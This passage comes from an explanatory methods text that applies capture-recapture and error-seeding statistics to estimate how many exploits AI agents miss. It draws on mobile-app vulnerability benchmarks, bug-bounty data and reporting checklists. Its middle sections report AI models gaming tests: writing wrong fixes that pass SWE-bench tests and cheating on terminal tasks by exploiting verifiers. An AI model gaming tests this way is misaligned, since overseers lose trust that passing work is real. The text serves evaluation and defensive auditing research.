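The best overlap data come from *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which had five coding agents look for vulnerabilities in 13 open-source Android apps. An agent had two hours to write one exploit, either as a malicious app on the victim's phone or as an attack from outside with an ordinary user account. Each agent attempted every task twice, both with the app's source code and without it.

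A program replayed each exploit and checked whether it broke one of the app's security rules, for example by changing the phone's location as recorded by a home-automation server. The researchers then replayed the successful exploits on versions of the app with a known vulnerability patched. Following the same-repair rule, they attributed an exploit to a vulnerability if the patch stopped the exploit from working. They had patches for 24 vulnerabilities, and the agents' exploits matched 19 of them.

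Zhang and colleagues list which agent found which vulnerability, so the formula can be applied to any two agents. The table shows five of the ten pairs.

| Pair of agents | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol | 13 and 14 | 10 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 and 9 | 7 | 18.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 | 9 and 10 | 6 | 15.0 |
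| GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 | 14 and 10 | 10 | 14.0 |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 and 9 | 5 | 10.8 |

All ten estimates are below 19, the number of vulnerabilities the five agents found together, and 24 are known to exist. GPT-5.6-Sol found everything Opus 5 found, so a team with only these two agents would have estimated a total of 14 and concluded that GPT-5.6-Sol had missed nothing. Comparing GPT-5.6-Sol with the other four agents combined raises the estimated total to only 20.

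Using all five lists separately does better. Only one agent found each of seven vulnerabilities, and exactly two agents found each of two others, so the Chao1 lower bound, with agents in place of attempts, is about 29 vulnerabilities. That figure is fragile, since it would drop to 24 if just one of the seven had had a second finder.

The agents' refusals complicate these comparisons. Opus 4.8 refused to continue in 25 percent of its runs and Opus 5 in 42 percent. Random refusals would shorten an agent's list without biasing the estimate, because they would reduce $n_1$ and $m$ by the same proportion. But Opus 4.8 refused mostly when the task was to write a malicious app, so its list is missing more of one kind of vulnerability.

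Running the same agent again rarely turned up a different vulnerability. In 44 cases, an agent succeeded on both attempts at a task and the researchers could identify the vulnerabilities behind both exploits. The vulnerabilities were the same in 42 of those cases, though the exploit code varied much more. A second run of one agent is therefore a poor substitute for an independent searcher, and the overlap between the two runs mainly measures the agent's consistency.

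### Repeated runs and a stronger attacker

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* shows the same consistency in the number of exploitable tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. It succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three separate runs. These successes covered 35 different tasks in total, 29 of which it exploited in at least two runs.

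These totals imply that it succeeded on 21 tasks in all three runs, eight in two and six in only one. A typical pair of runs shares about 24 tasks, which gives an estimate of 34 exploitable tasks. That is one fewer than the 35 tasks exploited across the three runs.

An older attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, had succeeded on only 11 of the same 49 tasks. If it had been equally consistent, repeated runs would have given an estimated total not far above 11, and their overlap would not have revealed the tasks that the newer model could exploit. The preprint concludes that the rate of exploitable tasks depends on both the tests and the attacker, and recommends naming the attacker and repeating the run.

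### What the terminal-task audit can't show

The audit in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, three leading models, tried to cheat on command-line tasks seems ideal for capture-recapture. Zeng and colleagues count 1,860 tasks, 409 of them exploitable. Zhong and colleagues gave a total of 1,968 because they counted 108 tasks twice, which appear in more than one benchmark.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, released the audit's runs with a breakdown by model:

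| Model | Tasks attacked | Runs that cheated | Runs that solved the task honestly | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 323 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 321 | 1,495 | 38 | 630 |
| GPT-5.4 | 313 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 |

The breakdown gives the number of cheating runs but not how many tasks each model exploited or how many exploited tasks any two models shared, so it isn't enough to estimate overlap.

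Even with a task-by-task list of these runs, the estimate would be wrong because of how the audit chose its tasks. In the first stage, the models made more than 40,000 attempts across all 1,860 tasks. In the second stage, which produced the released runs, they attacked only the 395 tasks on which some model had already cheated, and the researchers confirmed 331 of them. If two models each exploited 300 of those 331 tasks independently, they would share about 272, and the estimate would be 331 no matter how many of the other 1,500 tasks were exploitable. A correct estimate requires each model's first-stage results, with the same number of attempts per model.

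Opus solved the task honestly in 42 percent of its runs, despite instructions to cheat. An exploit may therefore be missing from its list because Opus solved the task without one. Comparing models fairly would require separating tasks that a model failed to exploit from tasks that it solved honestly.

Later results suggest that the three models shared blind spots. Claude Opus 5 alone exploited 87.3 percent of Zeng and colleagues' 102 Terminal Bench tasks without seeing the verifier's code, while the three models together had exploited 53 percent of the tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap is only rough evidence.

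### How often people find the same vulnerability

Security researchers have measured a similar overlap, which they call *rediscovery*, between human searchers. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 software vulnerabilities and counted those that at least two parties had reported.

| Software | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 14% |
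| Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |
| All sources together | 12.7% |

Ozment (2005) had earlier found a rate of just under 8 percent in Microsoft's security bulletins.

The table uses corrected figures. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier explained that the first version of their study had relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports by the same person. Counting two runs of the same exploiter as two independent searchers is the same mistake.

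If people searched independently and flaws stayed open, a 12.7 percent rediscovery rate would mean that the other searchers had found about one in eight of all the flaws. But searchers can't rediscover a flaw once the vendor has patched it. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Patching therefore lowers the rediscovery rate, which makes the estimated total number of flaws too high.

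By comparison, 12 of the 19 vulnerabilities in MobileCybench (63 percent) were each found by at least two agents. This gap doesn't show that AI agents search more alike than people do, because the agents all had the same apps, time limit and unpatched targets, while human bug hunters choose their own targets over many years.

Rediscovery also depends on how many people are looking. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research on programs that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which found that duplicate reports rose disproportionately when the pandemic brought in more researchers. This is consistent with most newcomers finding the same easy flaws first. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the probability of rediscovery to estimate how hard a flaw is to find.

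### Planting flaws on purpose

A team can also put flaws into the target itself and see how many of them the search finds. Software engineers call this *error seeding*. If the team plants $K$ flaws and the search finds $k$ of them along with $n$ natural ones, the estimated number of natural flaws is

$$\hat{N} = n \cdot \frac{K}{k}$$

The Lincoln–Petersen formula, which estimates the size of an animal population from a marked sample, can also estimate the number of natural flaws, with the planted flaws as the marked sample. If a search finds 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 natural ones, it has found 75 percent of the planted flaws, so there should be about 40 natural flaws in total.

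The calculation assumes that planted and natural flaws are equally hard to find. If the search is only half as likely to find a natural flaw as a planted one, it has found 37.5 percent of the natural flaws, and their real total is 80.

Natural flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. People can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about, and an exploiter's training data probably covers the same kinds. A planted flaw also has to work reliably and be easy to detect, which favours simple mechanisms over ones that need several steps, and it may stand out from the code around it. Natural flaws are the ones that remain after developers, reviewers and earlier users removed those they noticed. A team can reduce this bias by planting flaws copied from real incidents or by restoring old flaws that developers had fixed.

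*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. It starts from 89 Terminal Bench tasks and plants two kinds of shortcut, a hidden copy of the solution and readable test files. Software detects when an agent uses one of them, so no model has to judge whether the agent cheated. The paper states that this instrumentation observes only the planted hacks. To reduce the number of unknown natural exploits, the benchmark uses a version of Terminal Bench in which 28 tasks had been revised after community review.

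This design works well for measuring how often agents cheat, but it is a narrow test of coverage because an exploiter that knew only these two tricks could get a perfect score. A high score on planted flaws therefore can't establish broad coverage, but a search that misses a readable answer file has probably missed less obvious exploits too.

A planted secret differs from a planted flaw because it only reveals that an attacker has broken in. Zhang and colleagues included general checks of this kind, which looked for leaked secrets, altered records and crashes. In the malicious-app setting, 80 runs broke a rule specific to the app, such as one about who may report the phone's location, and none set off a general check. A team using only the general checks would have recorded no successful attacks in that setting.

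MobileCybench's own 24 vulnerabilities are natural, so they avoid the bias of planted flaws, but the list depends on what the researchers and agents found. Zhang and colleagues discovered 23 of the 24 while building or running the benchmark, and at least one came from an agent under test, so an agent's discovery could add to the list used for scoring. The agents matched 19 of the 24, or 79 percent. Their true coverage is probably lower, because the list leaves out vulnerabilities that neither the researchers nor the agents noticed, as well as findings for which the researchers hadn't finished a working patch and test.

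### Scoring tools against each other's finds

If nobody has a list of known flaws, a competition can pool the flaws that all the tools found and use those as the list. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) did this for four tools that tested a car maker's AI assistant. The tools looked for drivers' questions that the assistant answered without giving the relevant safety warning from the manual. The organisers also ran a simple baseline in which a language model wrote questions about randomly chosen warnings.

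The organisers collected the failing questions from every tool and grouped them with *k-means*, which sorts items into a chosen number of clusters. They chose the number by measuring how well the questions fitted their own cluster compared with the nearest other one. A tool's coverage was the share of clusters that contained at least one of its failing questions.

| | Clusters covered | Warnings in the manual that the assistant left out |
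|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, the winning tool | 83% | 54% |
| Random baseline | 85% | 41% |

The figures for the baseline are averages of its eight published results. Its pooled coverage was slightly higher than that of ATLAS, which had the highest coverage of the four tools, and it reached 94 percent in one setting. Counting against the manual's list of warnings shows a difference that the clusters do not. The percentages are also much lower on that list, partly because it includes warnings that no tool got the assistant to omit. Some of those omissions may be impossible to trigger, so the second column may understate coverage of real failures.

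Pooled coverage overstates true coverage because the pool leaves out any failure that every tool missed. In MobileCybench, GPT-5.6-Sol found 74 percent of the 19 pooled vulnerabilities but only 58 percent of the 24 known ones. A tool's score also depends on which other tools contribute to the pool, and a tool pooled alone always scores 100 percent. Opus 5 found 10 of the 19, or 53 percent. If only the two Claude agents had contributed, the pool would have held 13 vulnerabilities, and Opus 5 would have scored 77 percent with the same finds.

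Scoring each tool only on what the others found removes the credit it gets for adding its own finds to the pool. The other four agents found 16 vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6-Sol found 11 of them, or 69 percent. This is the fraction $m/n_2$ from the Lincoln–Petersen formula, so it still overstates coverage when all the tools miss the same vulnerabilities. Pooling is more reliable for ranking tools than for measuring coverage, as long as the clusters separate the failures people care about.

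### What each check can support

| Check | What a good result supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Few singletons in one search's record | The same exploiter is unlikely to find anything new soon | Exploits that this exploiter hardly ever tries |
| High overlap between runs of one exploiter | The exploiter's results are repeatable | Exploits that this exploiter hardly ever tries |
| High overlap between different exploiters | Few exploits remain that these exploiters can find | Blind spots that they share |
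| Most planted flaws found | The search can find flaws of the planted kinds | Other kinds, and harder examples of the same kinds |
| Most known natural flaws found | The search does about as well as the people and tools that made the list | Flaws missing from the list |
| High pooled coverage | The tool found most of what its competitors found | Anything that every tool missed |

A poor result is easier to interpret than a good one. If a second exploiter finds many exploits that the first missed, or the search misses planted flaws, its coverage is incomplete even if the estimates are high. Combining the checks is most useful when they fail for different reasons. For example, a team could plant a few flaws copied from old incidents, run exploiters from two developers, and give only one exploiter the verifier's code. Access to code can change what a search finds. In MobileCybench, the agents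 found seven vulnerabilities only when they had the source code and two only when they didn't.

None of these checks accounts for what a later, stronger exploiter might find, and the comparison between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 shows how much one change of model can add.

### What to put in a report of a search

A reader can't interpret "we found 38 exploits" without knowing who searched, for how long and how they counted. A useful report includes:

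- the exact version of the target and the verifier, and any failures that the verifier can't recognise
- each exploiter's model, prompt, tools and access to the verifier's code, and how often it refused
- the number of attempts and separate runs, and why the search stopped
- the rule for treating two exploits as the same, fixed before the run, with a count under one finer or coarser rule
- the number of times the search found each exploit, including how many it found exactly once
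- a table of which exploiter found which exploit
- the number of planted flaws of each kind, and how many the search found
- the exploits that still work after repairs, and the share of honest solutions that still pass
- for any coverage percentage, the list or estimate in its denominator

A table of finds takes little space and lets other people calculate overlaps themselves. Zhang and colleagues published one that includes the vulnerabilities whose details they had to withhold, so readers can test the Lincoln–Petersen estimate against their results but not against the terminal audit's.

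In the example that opened this section, the team could write: "Two exploiters from different developers made 5,000 attempts each. We counted exploits as the same if one repair stops both. One exploiter found 30 and the other found 20, with 12 in common. The overlap suggests a total of about 50, but that is probably low, because both exploiters missed the same five of our 20 planted flaws." If each exploiter had missed five flaws independently, they would have shared about one miss on average, so missing the same five would be unlikely.
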